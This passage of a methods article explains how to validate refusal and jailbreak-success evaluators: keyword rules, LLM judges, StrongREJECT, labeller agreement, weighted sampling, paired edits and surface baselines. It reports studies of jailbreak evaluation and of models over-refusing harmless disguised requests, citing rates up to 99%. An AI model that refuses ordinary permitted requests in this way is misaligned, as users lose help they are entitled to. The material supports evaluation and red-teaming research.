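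A definition can also be broader than its name suggests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent models disguised versions of harmful and harmless requests, and the models often replied by repeating the disguised text. They instructed their refusal judge to count such repetition, and irrelevant replies, as refusals. They had two other language models annotate a sample of responses. After weighting, one annotator classed 63% of the judge's refusals as repetition or irrelevance, and the other 49%. The judge was following its instructions, but anyone who takes "refusal" to mean that the model recognised a request and declined it would misread about half of the count.

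### Separating non-refusal from harmful help

Early research on jailbreaks often counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that this exaggerates success, because attackers want useful information and many non-refusals contain none. They tried to reproduce one attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The paper that reported the attack included a truncated response that seemed to contain dangerous instructions, but the full responses Souly, Lu and colleagues obtained were generally vacuous or incoherent.

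Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a judge decide whether a response refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does any non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales, even if it sounds menacing. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. Because the formula takes an average, a very convincing response with no specific content also scores 0.5. A plausible but wrong answer may score highly too, because a convincing response isn't necessarily correct. Souly and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing requests with verifiable answers that someone with internet access could write up within an hour.

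To test the score, they collected responses from four models to 60 forbidden requests under 17 jailbreak methods. Five people rated each response, and the median rating became the reference label for 1,361 pairs of request and response. The comparison put every evaluator on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Evaluator | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation with humans across jailbreak methods |
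|---|---|---|
| String matching for refusals | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Judge that checks for refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

String matching overstated success and also failed to rank the methods correctly. With only 17 methods, the correlation of −0.39 may be due to chance, but it offers no support for using the rule to compare attacks. By contrast, the phrase rule of Helm and colleagues ranked 82 models much as a judge did. Souly and colleagues attribute the overstatement to the tendency of jailbreaks to make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. The attacks that best suppress refusals may therefore produce some of the worst answers.

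Newer experiments have the same problem. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied several evaluators to responses to eight attacks. For one attack, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases (96%) as successes, while a judge with StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4 (2.7%). Of the 50 responses they reviewed, 31 merely restated the request in English. They had no reference labels for the rest, so the judge's figure may also be inaccurate, but 96% is clearly far too high.

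Nguyen and colleagues also show why a definition has to specify the unit. Many studies generate several responses to each request and count the request as a success if any response passes, which gives a proxy more chances to flag a request wrongly. If the proxy wrongly flags 1% of responses, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, of requests with 90 responses each, so a specificity of 0.99 for responses becomes about 0.40 for requests. Evaluators who report rates per request need to validate the proxy on requests.

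### Refused is not the same as safe

Treating refusal as a sign of safety made some sense when developers trained chatbots either to comply fully or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI moved away from this approach with GPT-5. OpenAI trained the model to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that includes a brief explanation and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, and a flat refusal gets little because it is not very helpful.

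The policy changed as well. The test for requests about wrongdoing used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. It is now "meaningful facilitation", or whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The policy allows a broad overview of common car theft methods but not targeted or highly actionable support. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites a growing body of research elsewhere on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals, so the change is not confined to one company.

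Safe partial answers can make refusal rates misleading. Suppose an older model refuses 90 of 100 risky requests and gives 10 harmful answers, while a newer one refuses 50, gives 45 safe partial answers and gives 5 harmful ones. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 50%, but the number of harmful answers halves. A rule that identifies refusals by set phrases may also measure them incorrectly. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 began with an apology, declined to give specifications for igniting fireworks, and then listed relevant standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Whether this is a refusal is debatable, but that hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the response was safe.

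Yuan and colleagues grade safety and helpfulness separately, and average helpfulness only over the safe responses. Under their policy, whether a response is safe also depends on the request, so labellers need to see both. For example, if a user openly states an intention to harm someone, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

Refusal can also be a poor sign of safety because a model may refuse almost everything. Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. When the requests were disguised, the models refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful ones, but also between 30% and 99% of the harmless ones. One model refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. Its high refusal rate on disguised harmful requests therefore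 doesn't show whether it could still tell them apart from harmless ones.

Harmless requests also revealed a fault in the second judge that Zhang and colleagues used to detect successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the share of responses it flagged was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate for all four models. A perfect judge would give the same result if every non-refusal contained real harmful help, so this alone would not prove the judge wrong. However, the judge also flagged between 61% and 70% of the responses to harmless requests in plain text, where there was no attack to succeed, so its specificity on those responses was only 0.30 to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was mostly detecting non-refusal, and they reported no attack success rates.

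### Giving a judge the definition

Alloula and colleagues tested whether a judge applies a precise definition when evaluators paste it into the prompt. They tested 13 judges, mostly on users' requests rather than models' responses, using a base safety policy and two variants. One variant classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even in a neutral question about where to find help.

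The variants should have changed over 15% of the verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15. Under the base policy, their accuracy was within about 0.02 of their accuracy with no policy in the prompt. In ordinary validation, then, high agreement with human labels does not show that a judge is using the team's definition if that definition resembles the one the judge learned in training.

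The judges could follow unusual instructions in other circumstances. Most correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although some still flagged 15% to 45% of conventionally unsafe texts that had nothing to do with sport. When Alloula and colleagues kept the two variant policies but removed the concept of safety and called the classes "1" and "2", the judges became more than twice as responsive to the changes. The judges therefore probably did not simply misunderstand the policies.

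One check is to give a judge two versions of the definition that differ on known examples, and count how many of its verdicts on those examples change in the right direction. It may also help to have the judge answer narrow, neutral questions like the four above, and then apply the policy to its answers with a fixed rule. This goes further than the experiment with neutral class names, so it would need its own test.

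### Writing the guide and measuring agreement

A labelling guide needs the questions labellers answer, the rule for combining their answers, and examples on both sides of each boundary. It should also specify whether labellers see the request, how much of a long response they read, and what they do when they cannot judge whether a response is correct. In a pilot, at least two people label the same outputs independently, without seeing the proxy's results.

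Suppose two people label 200 responses in a pilot. Both label the same 6 as harmful, each labels 5 others as harmful that the other does not, and both label the remaining 184 as harmless. They agree on 190 responses, or 95%. But each of them called only 11 responses harmful, so they would often have agreed even if they had chosen those 11 at random. The expected chance agreement is 0.055² + 0.945², or about 0.896. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

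κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.950 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.52.

Agreement on harmful answers, the rare class, is 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 5 + 5), or 55%, compared with 97% for harmless ones. The judge's repeated labels in the audit by Nutfullin and colleagues had the same weakness for refusals. A reference sample with such low agreement on harmful answers is a weak basis for measuring sensitivity, even if overall agreement is high.

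Kappa also depends on prevalence. Suppose two labellers each recognise 90% of harmful outputs and 98% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If half the outputs are harmful, they agree on 89% and kappa is 0.78. If 5% are harmful, they agree on 95% but kappa is only 0.61. Because the labellers are equally skilled in both cases, a universal cut-off for acceptable kappa makes little sense, and reporting the full table of agreements is better. For more than two labellers or for ordered categories, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

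If 5% of outputs are harmful, a random pilot of 200 contains only about ten harmful ones. Adding outputs that are likely to be harmful, or close to a boundary, shows more of the places where the guide is unclear, but the agreement figures then apply to that enriched mixture and not to ordinary outputs.

The remedy for a disagreement between labellers depends on its cause. If one labeller overlooked a sentence, a second reading settles it. If the guide does not cover the case, someone has to make a ruling, add it to the guide and correct earlier labels that conflict with it. A third person or a majority vote can settle the rest, but the original votes should stay on file. Dropping disputed outputs makes the proxy look more accurate than it is, because it removes many of the cases that a proxy is most likely to get wrong.

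Missing labels can cause a similar bias. One of the language models that Zhang and colleagues used as annotators declined to label 27 of 200 responses. It skipped 20% of the responses to harmful requests and 8% of those to harmless ones. Human annotators may also skip distressing material, and Alloula and colleagues allowed theirs to do so. Skipped outputs are unlikely to be typical, so evaluators should count them by category and find other labellers for them if possible.

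### Sampling both flagged and unflagged outputs

If a team labels only flagged outputs, it can estimate the proxy's precision but not its sensitivity, because all the harmful answers that the proxy missed are among the unflagged outputs. Every harmful answer in the sample is one that the proxy caught, so a naive calculation gives a sensitivity of 100%.

The remedy is to sample both groups, at different rates if necessary, and weight the results. Suppose a proxy flags 600 of 10,000 outputs. The team labels half of the flagged outputs and a tenth of the unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group:

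| | All outputs | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 210 | 2 | 420 |
| Unflagged | 9,400 | 940 | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,240 | 224 | | 560 |

Each labelled output represents two outputs in the flagged group and ten in the unflagged group. Precision is 210/300, or 70%. Sensitivity is 420/560, or 0.75. An estimated 180 (600 − 420) of the 9,440 harmless outputs were wrongly flagged, so specificity is about 0.98. Without the weights, sensitivity would appear to be 210/224, or 0.94, and prevalence 18% instead of 5.6%.

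These estimates are not equally certain. The 95% confidence interval for precision, by the Wilson method for proportions, runs from 65% to 75%. For the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful, the estimate is 1.5% and the interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which corresponds to between 84 and 234 missed harmful answers. To get an interval for sensitivity, let T be the estimated number caught (420) and M the estimated number missed (140). The standard error of ln(T/M) is approximately

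√[(1 − 0.70)/210 + (1 − 0.0149)/14] = 0.27.

Since ln(420/140) is 1.10, the 95% interval for the logarithm is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.27. Converting back to T/(T + M) gives a sensitivity between 0.64 and 0.84. The 14 missed answers account for about 98% of the variance, so labelling the other 300 flagged outputs would hardly narrow the interval. Labelling four times as many unflagged outputs would narrow it to about 0.70 to 0.80, if harmful answers turned up at the same rate.

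A small check of unflagged outputs can be falsely reassuring. If a team labels 100 of them and finds nothing harmful, the true share could still be about 3%, by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the sample size. In this example, that would mean 282 missed answers and a sensitivity of only 0.60. If the proxy gives scores, the team can divide unflagged outputs into bands and sample more heavily just below the threshold. It can also use a second proxy, based on different features, to choose which outputs to sample more heavily. With either method, the team still has to label some of the outputs that look least suspicious.

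Labelling mistakes also matter much more in the unflagged group. If the labellers wrongly mark 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, they will produce about 9 false positives among the 940, which could account for 9 of the 14 apparent misses. The corrected estimate would then be 50 missed answers instead of 140, and sensitivity would be 0.89. Rereading every apparent miss is therefore worthwhile, provided the team also rereads some of the outputs labelled harmless, so that it doesn't correct errors in only one direction.

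The intervals above assume that the outputs are independent. If the 10,000 outputs are 100 responses to each of 100 requests, the proxy may miss nearly all the harmful answers to one request. In that case, the team should spread its sample over many requests and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole requests, which usually gives wider intervals.

### Comparing six evaluators with human labels

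Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six proxies for jailbreak success against two sets of human labels. HarmBench is a trained classifier. The other five use a general language model as a judge, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences in results would reflect their methods. JailbreakBench gives a single verdict, JailbreakRadar applies three criteria, and StrongREJECT scores refusal, specificity and convincingness. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, while JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the response before judging them.

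JailbreakQR has 400 request-response pairs, including refusals. Three annotators labelled each pair as failed, partially successful or successful, with an alpha of 0.823, and Mu counted partial success as success. JailMeter-Eva has 330 pairs, all non-refusals, and its annotators labelled 73 as successful. A rule that only detects refusals could not distinguish those 73 from the rest.

JADES performed best on both datasets, followed by StrongREJECT and then HarmBench. The percentages that Mu reports for JailMeter-Eva imply these counts:

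| Evaluator | Successes found, of 73 | False flags, of 257 | Total flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 77 | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 80 | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 85 | 85.5% |

JailbreakBench's accuracy was 85.5%, but a rule that never flagged anything would score 78%. It counted only 12 more successful attacks than the human labellers did, because its 18 misses offset most of its 30 false flags. In identifying which attacks worked, however, it made three times as many mistakes as JADES. JADES and StrongREJECT differed by only 7 mistakes, which could be chance.

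Mu notes that precision was substantially lower on JailMeter-Eva than on JailbreakQR, partly because successes were rarer, and concludes that ambiguous non-refusals are harder to classify. For JADES, prevalence seems to explain the whole difference. Judging from its results on JailbreakQR, about 210 of the 400 pairs were successes, and JADES found about 91% of them and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest. It did slightly better on JailMeter-Eva, where it found 92% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. Its precision still fell from about 95% to 87%, because successes made up 22% of the pairs instead of roughly half. StrongREJECT shows the same pattern. JailMeter-Eva may well be harder for other evaluators, but a drop in precision alone does not establish that.

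The same team created JADES and JailbreakQR, so the dataset could favour that team's definition of success. It is reassuring that JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which comes from the team behind a competing evaluator. Part of the gap between evaluators may still reflect different definitions of success. JailbreakRadar, for instance, can count a relevant response as successful if it adds some substance and expresses willingness to help, even if it does not provide the requested information. The results also apply only to English text and to one underlying judge, which differs from the judge originally used with some of the evaluators.

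### When annotators disagree about the category itself

Collecting more labels can reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but it doesn't settle what "harmful" should mean. Alloula and colleagues point out that a request about alcohol may be unsafe by the standards of many Arabic-speaking countries and unremarkable elsewhere, and that accurate journalism may need descriptions of violence that a general chatbot should avoid. Annotators from one place or profession may agree almost perfectly and still produce labels that are wrong for another use.

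Majority votes and medians can hide such disagreements. If five people rate a response 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 on a scale of harm, the median is 1, the same as for a response that all five rate 1. A proxy that flags both responses appears to make two equal mistakes, although two of the five labellers would agree with one of the flags. If the same labellers are repeatedly in the minority on the same kind of response, they are probably applying a different definition, and outvoting them only selects the definition that more of the panel happened to use.

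Separate answers to narrow questions also let the team calculate the proxy's error rates under each definition. Suppose the sample of 1,240 outputs includes 210 harmful answers among the flagged outputs, 30 of them only partial, and 14 among the unflagged ones, 10 of them only partial. If partial answers count as harmful, precision is 70% and sensitivity is 0.75. If they do not, the proxy catches an estimated 360 harmful answers and misses 40, so precision is 60% and sensitivity is 0.90. A team that screens for any dangerous detail would probably use the first pair of figures, while one that counts only complete, usable answers would use the second.

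## Testing whether the proxy follows the category or the surface of the text

A labelled sample shows how often a proxy is right, but not why. The apology detector described earlier could match the readers' labels perfectly without detecting refusals, and readers can make the same mistake. More labels of the same kind will not reveal this. Evaluators have to alter the text, measure how well surface features alone predict the labels, or check the proxy against text it did not use.

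### Paired edits

The most direct test is to make two separate edits to an output, one that changes the surface but keeps the category, and one that changes the category but keeps as much of the surface as possible. For example, if the output is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", rewriting it as "That is something I won't do" removes the apology but keeps the refusal. Rewriting it as "I'm sorry for the delay, here are the steps", followed by the steps, keeps the apology but removes the refusal. A proxy that detects refusals should change its label only after the second edit, whereas a proxy that detects apologies changes its label only after the first.

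Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into two numbers:

S = P(the verdict stays the same | the edit keeps the category)

R = P(the verdict changes | the edit changes the category)

S and R each mean little without the other, because a useless judge can score perfectly on either one. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues point out that research on judges has mostly measured S, by checking whether verdicts stay the same when length, format or order changes, and that a judge with a constant verdict would pass every such check. The sum S + R − 1 works much like Youden's J and equals 0 for both useless judges, but it doesn't show which of the two problems a judge has.

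The experiment concerns a narrow category, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Seven types of edit were meant to make a sentence overclaim. Four widened its scope, for example by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. Three strengthened the claim itself, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Five control edits, such as changing the formatting or reordering clauses, were meant to leave the claim unchanged.

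To keep language models from grading their own work, one family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the seven judges came from neither. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. An edit counted only if at least two of them agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 of the 288 category-changing edits and 96 of the 190 controls. Each judge gave a graded score, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-off so that S was at least 0.90 for every judge.

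On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference (S = 0.945), but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have made one (R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had an R of 0.093, not far above the 2% of control edits that changed its verdict. Judges responded to 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but to only 21% of those that removed a hedge.

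The control edits were harder to write than one might expect. At first, the model that lengthened sentences padded them with phrases such as "as is well known", which is itself a claim. Annotators judged that 67.4% of 46 such edits had changed what the sentence asserted. A filter for these phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether added detail alters a claim, so Chen and colleagues dropped both types of lengthening edit. That was the right decision, but it means the S of 0.945 covers formatting, formality and word order and omits length, one of the best-documented influences on judges.

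A low R can also have several explanations. A judge may detect a change that is too small to move its score across the cut-off. Scores can also vary by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own grade on only 41% of items, but this variation should affect control edits about as often as other edits, and control edits changed its verdict only 8% of the time. Most importantly, the edits are deliberately minimal, so an R of 0.319 does not measure the judges' sensitivity to overclaiming in ordinary text, where the exaggeration may be much cruder. The figure also does not transfer to refusals or harmful answers. The difference between declining and helping is usually larger than the difference between "may improve" and "improves", so a refusal judge could well have a higher R.

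Even a high R and S would not prove that the proxy follows the category, because they cover only the edits that someone thought of. If no edit removes the apology from a refusal, the test will not reveal that a proxy is only detecting apologies. The test needs fairly few pairs, though. With 100 of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.89 to 0.98 for an S of 0.95 and about 0.24 to 0.42 for an R of 0.32, which is precise enough to reveal a failure of this size.

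### A surface-only baseline

Besides testing the proxy with paired edits, it is worth testing the labels by training a predictor too simple to capture the category and measuring how often it agrees with them. If it agrees nearly as often as the proxy does, the proxy's agreement with the labels is weak evidence that the proxy tracks the category.

Chen and colleagues used three such predictors. One had only the length of each response. Another had ten simple measures, including counts of punctuation marks and the frequency of digits and hedging words. The third had short sequences of characters. They trained these on public datasets that researchers use to check judges and reward models, which are models that score responses during training, and tested them on parts of each dataset held back from training. Most of the datasets consist of pairs of responses, with a label for the preferred one.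 The best surface predictor chose the preferred response this often:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role assigned when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role assigned when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role assigned when the pair was built | 54.7% |

The range of 55% to 67% comes from four datasets. Chen and colleagues describe it as covering five, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses individually and has no pairs.

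The chance level for these figures is 50%. Each pair contains exactly one preferred response and the order is random, so a predictor with no information is right half the time, even if it always gives the same answer. With single outputs, the chance level for raw agreement depends on prevalence, so evaluators should compare J or kappa instead.

Trying to remove one surface cue can create another. To avoid rewarding a preference for long responses, RewardBench tried to keep the preferred response no longer than the other. In the published dataset, the preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter response is correct 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench has the lowest figure in the table, probably because it deliberately varies style, pairing good and bad answers at three levels of elaboration.

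The baseline is a better standard of comparison than chance. A judge that agrees with 67% of the MT-Bench votes has done no better than a crude surface predictor could. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the gap between the baseline and the level of agreement that people reach with the labels. If that level were 80%, a judge would have only 13 percentage points in which to show that it tracks more than surface features. These results do not show that any particular judge uses length, or that the labels are wrong. People may have voted for longer answers in MT-Bench because length impressed them or because the longer answers were more complete, and the baseline cannot distinguish the two.

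Total agreement can hide a judge's reliance on the surface, so it helps to split the pairs by whether the surface predictor was right. Suppose it was right on 67% of pairs and two judges each agree with 80% of the labels. The first judge is right on 80% of the pairs in both groups. The second is right on 95% of the pairs where the surface predictor was right but only 50% of the rest, which is no better than chance, and its total is also 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.50 ≈ 0.80. If the surface is misleading more often in the setting where the judges will be used, the second judge will do worse than the first.

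The baseline is most damaging when labels record how someone produced the texts. Chen and colleagues ran the same predictors on a dataset that some of them had helped build, where a response's label followed from its role in the pair. The predictors chose correctly 99.6% of the time. A team could easily create this problem with refusals, for example by having one model write all the refusals and another all the answers. Even if every label were correct, a proxy's agreement with them would be almost no evidence that it detects refusing, because it might only be distinguishing between the two models.

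A weak baseline is less conclusive than a strong one because it rules out only the features that the predictors had, and a better predictor might find others. Surface and content also overlap. Short sequences of characters can capture parts of words such as "can't", which in a refusal is both style and content.

### Rewriting the output or the instructions

Small edits leave most of a text unchanged, so a broader test is to rewrite whole outputs in another style, have people label the new versions without seeing the old labels, and run the proxy on both versions. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues described earlier, rewriting responses as stories raised the HarmBench judge's missed-harm rate (one minus its sensitivity) by 0.24. Rewriting them as news reports raised it from 0.12 to 0.24.

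Overall accuracy can hide such changes. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6 on stories, but its accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.91 because its false flags fell from 6 to 3.

Error totals also understate instability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The HarmBench judge flagged 44 harmful originals and 32 harmful stories, so at least 12 of those verdicts changed. It flagged 11 harmless originals and 7 harmless stories, so at least 4 of those changed. The judge's S for this rewrite was therefore at most 0.84, and lower if some verdicts changed the other way. Recording both verdicts for each pair would give the exact figure.

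Evaluators can also rewrite a judge's instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) has complied with a written safety policy. They kept the record of the agent's actions fixed and reworded the policy in three ways: restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators all had to agree that a rewording preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope, exceptions and burden of proof.

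They also ran the original prompt three times, because a judge's verdict may change even when nothing else does. Subtracting this rerun rate from the share of verdicts that changed after rewording gives the excess attributable to the wording. As a check in the other direction, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change many verdicts from unsafe to safe:

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Excess after equivalent rewording | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
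|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each type of rewording, but it changed nearly as many when rerun on the same wording. Without the reruns, it would have looked like one of the models most sensitive to wording. The table averages over the three types of rewording, and some individual figures are higher. In their summary, Weng and colleagues give the maximum excess as 9.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 after exceptions were moved to the front, but their detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after sentence restructuring.

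In Weng and colleagues' tests, the judges clearly responded to the meaning of the policy. Changing the policy from strict to lenient altered 32% to 71% of verdicts, and 515 of those 516 changes went in the expected direction. Equivalent rewording had an average excess of under 8% for every judge. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. They support the more modest conclusion that wording adds an error that could decide a close comparison, since between 2.9% and 7.4% of cases crossed the line between pass and fail when the policy was reworded.

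GPT-5.6-sol, the largest of the five judges, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than when rerun on the same text. The problem may therefore shrink as judges improve, although one model is weak evidence of a trend. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases and equivalent rewordings. But that figure does not subtract the changes that occur on reruns, so ordinary variation could account for most of them.

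The study's results depend on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the least stable under a second one, so a team should run the test on its own instructions. It should also decide in advance how to count verdicts it cannot parse. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output in 153 comparisons, and counting all of those as changes would raise its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

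Neither kind of rewriting shows that a stable verdict is correct, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. When a full rewrite changes the verdict, the cause is hard to identify, because a story differs from a plain answer in length, vocabulary, sentence structure and much else. Once a rewrite has revealed a problem, small edits are better for finding the feature responsible.

### Checking the proxy on separate text

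Reference labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes validate a new score against a label that is easier to produce, such as the output of a keyword rule. This is risky when the score and the label come from the same stretch of text, or span. Campbell and Fiske warned that agreement between similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity, and two measures of the same fifty characters are very similar methods.

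Suppose a score measures how apologetic the first 50 characters of a response are, and a keyword rule labels the response 1 whenever those characters contain enough apologetic words. The score can then predict the label with an AUC of 1, even if the rest of the response is unrelated to its opening. If the rule is applied only to the text after the fiftieth character, and that text is unrelated to the opening, the AUC must be 0.5. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, base a test on this contrast. They keep the score unchanged, apply the keyword rule to the text outside the scored span, and compare both AUCs with the score's AUC for the category itself.

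The opening of a real output predicts something about the text that follows, so an AUC above 0.5 on the later text is expected. Part of this association may come from the category, since a response that opens with a refusal will probably contain refusal phrases later. To estimate that part, Weon and Kang shuffle the later labels among outputs of the same category, which preserves any association due to the category and removes the rest. If the association is clearly stronger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the score predicts later wording for some reason that the category labels do not explain.

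Their main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several passages. Two small models answered 2,000 questions. The score measured how different the openings of the two responses were, a signal that a system might use to decide which questions to pass to a better model. The cheap label came from searching the text for the reference answer, and the category was based on whether a judge considered the complete responses correct. Weon and Kang then varied only the length of the opening from which they computed both the score and the cheap label. With 50 characters, the results were as follows:

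| What the 50-character score was compared with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cheap label from the same 50 characters | 0.697 |
| Cheap label from the complete response | 0.529 |
| Cheap label from the text after the first 50 characters | 0.634 |
| Judged correctness | 0.513 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 0.184. From 120 characters onward, it never exceeded 0.045. The 50-character score's ability to rank correctness was statistically equivalent to chance, yet it would have looked the most convincing to anyone who checked only the easily obtained label, because it agreed with that label more than the score at any other length did.

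The middle rows show why Weon and Kang use separate text. Computing the keyword label from the complete response reduces the gap to 0.016, but only because the score is close to chance for both the label and correctness. When the label is computed from the later text alone, the AUC is 0.634, so the opening does help predict whether the reference answer will appear later, though not whether the response is correct. Shared text therefore accounts for only part of the original agreement. Another keyword rule might not help, since the score could agree with it for similarly superficial reasons.

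To identify what the score was responding to, Weon and Kang turned to OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring excessive refusal. They deleted each model's stock openings from 1,319 pairs of responses, recomputed the score from the remaining text and left all the labels as they were. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of characters at random positions:

| Compared with | AUC before | AUC without stock openings | Drop after random deletion |
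|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords in the scored span | 0.866 | 0.596 | 0.042 |
| Refusal keywords in later text | 0.765 | 0.447 | 0.024 |
| Judged refusal | 0.517 | 0.521 | Not applicable |

Deleting the stock openings removed most of the score's association with refusal keywords. Random deletion had little effect, so losing text was not itself the cause. The score's association with judged refusal was almost zero before the deletion and hardly changed. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a score can follow a template while appearing to follow refusal. The same deletion had much less effect on HotpotQA, where it lowered both keyword AUCs by only about 0.03, and the source of the remaining association is unknown.

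Weon and Kang acknowledge a limitation of the OR-Bench result. Both models used the same pair of openings on 850 of the prompts, and 64.4% of the pairs had identical scores. Weon and Kang's rules don't allow a formal verdict on the score with so many ties, but the before-and-after comparison is still informative.

Weon and Kang's most striking example is weaker still because its labels are unreliable. On XSTest, the score had an AUC of 0.985 against keywords from the same 50 characters but only 0.592 against judged refusal. The category was disagreement between the two models about whether to refuse. In the paper's own check of 109 prompts, the judge found such disagreement in 15.6%, while human reviewers settled on 2.8%. When Weon and Kang reduced the positive labels to match the human rate and repeated the analysis many times, 75% of the repetitions had too little data for a verdict. The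 gap between the two AUCs may be real, but these labels cannot establish it. HotpotQA is better evidence because correctness is less open to dispute than refusal, and its labels stayed the same as the span changed.

Using separate text also works in fewer cases than the other tests. If a judge uses the complete response, no separate text remains. A short refusal may consist entirely of its opening, and when the opening does determine the category, the score and the label can reasonably share it. Of the 20 combinations of dataset and span that Weon and Kang examined, 13 were inconclusive, usually because there were too few positive cases or too little text outside the span. Outsiders can rarely run the test. In a random sample of 38 papers on routing questions between models, Weon and Kang found none that had released the individual responses, and only 3 that had checked their labels against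 the category they claimed to measure.

### Testing for a specific unwanted attribute

Sometimes evaluators already suspect that a proxy is tracking a particular feature, such as response length or dialect. They can then test its discriminant validity, which is whether a measure stays distinct from something it is not supposed to measure. Dell and Rambachan's upper limits on correlations, mentioned earlier, do this but require someone to choose the limits. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, replaces the fixed limit with a comparison. The algorithm must predict the intended outcome with a lower average error than it predicts the unwanted attribute, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. If several outcomes are acceptable stand-ins for the intended one, the algorithm must predict each of them better than it predicts the attribute. Coston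 first recalibrates the predictions separately for each outcome so that differences in base rates don't drive the result. In a university admissions example, the test showed that an algorithm predicted the intended outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race.

For a refusal proxy, a team could test whether its scores predict human refusal labels better than they predict whether a response is shorter than the median. With squared error, even a useless proxy could seem to predict refusal better, because always predicting the base rate gives an average error of 0.09 for a category that covers 10% of outputs, but 0.25 for an attribute that half of them have. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. Passing shows only that the proxy predicts refusal better than length, so it can still make many of its mistakes on short answers. The test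 also covers only the attributes that the team chose to include.

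## Testing the proxy on models, datasets and attacks it was not built on

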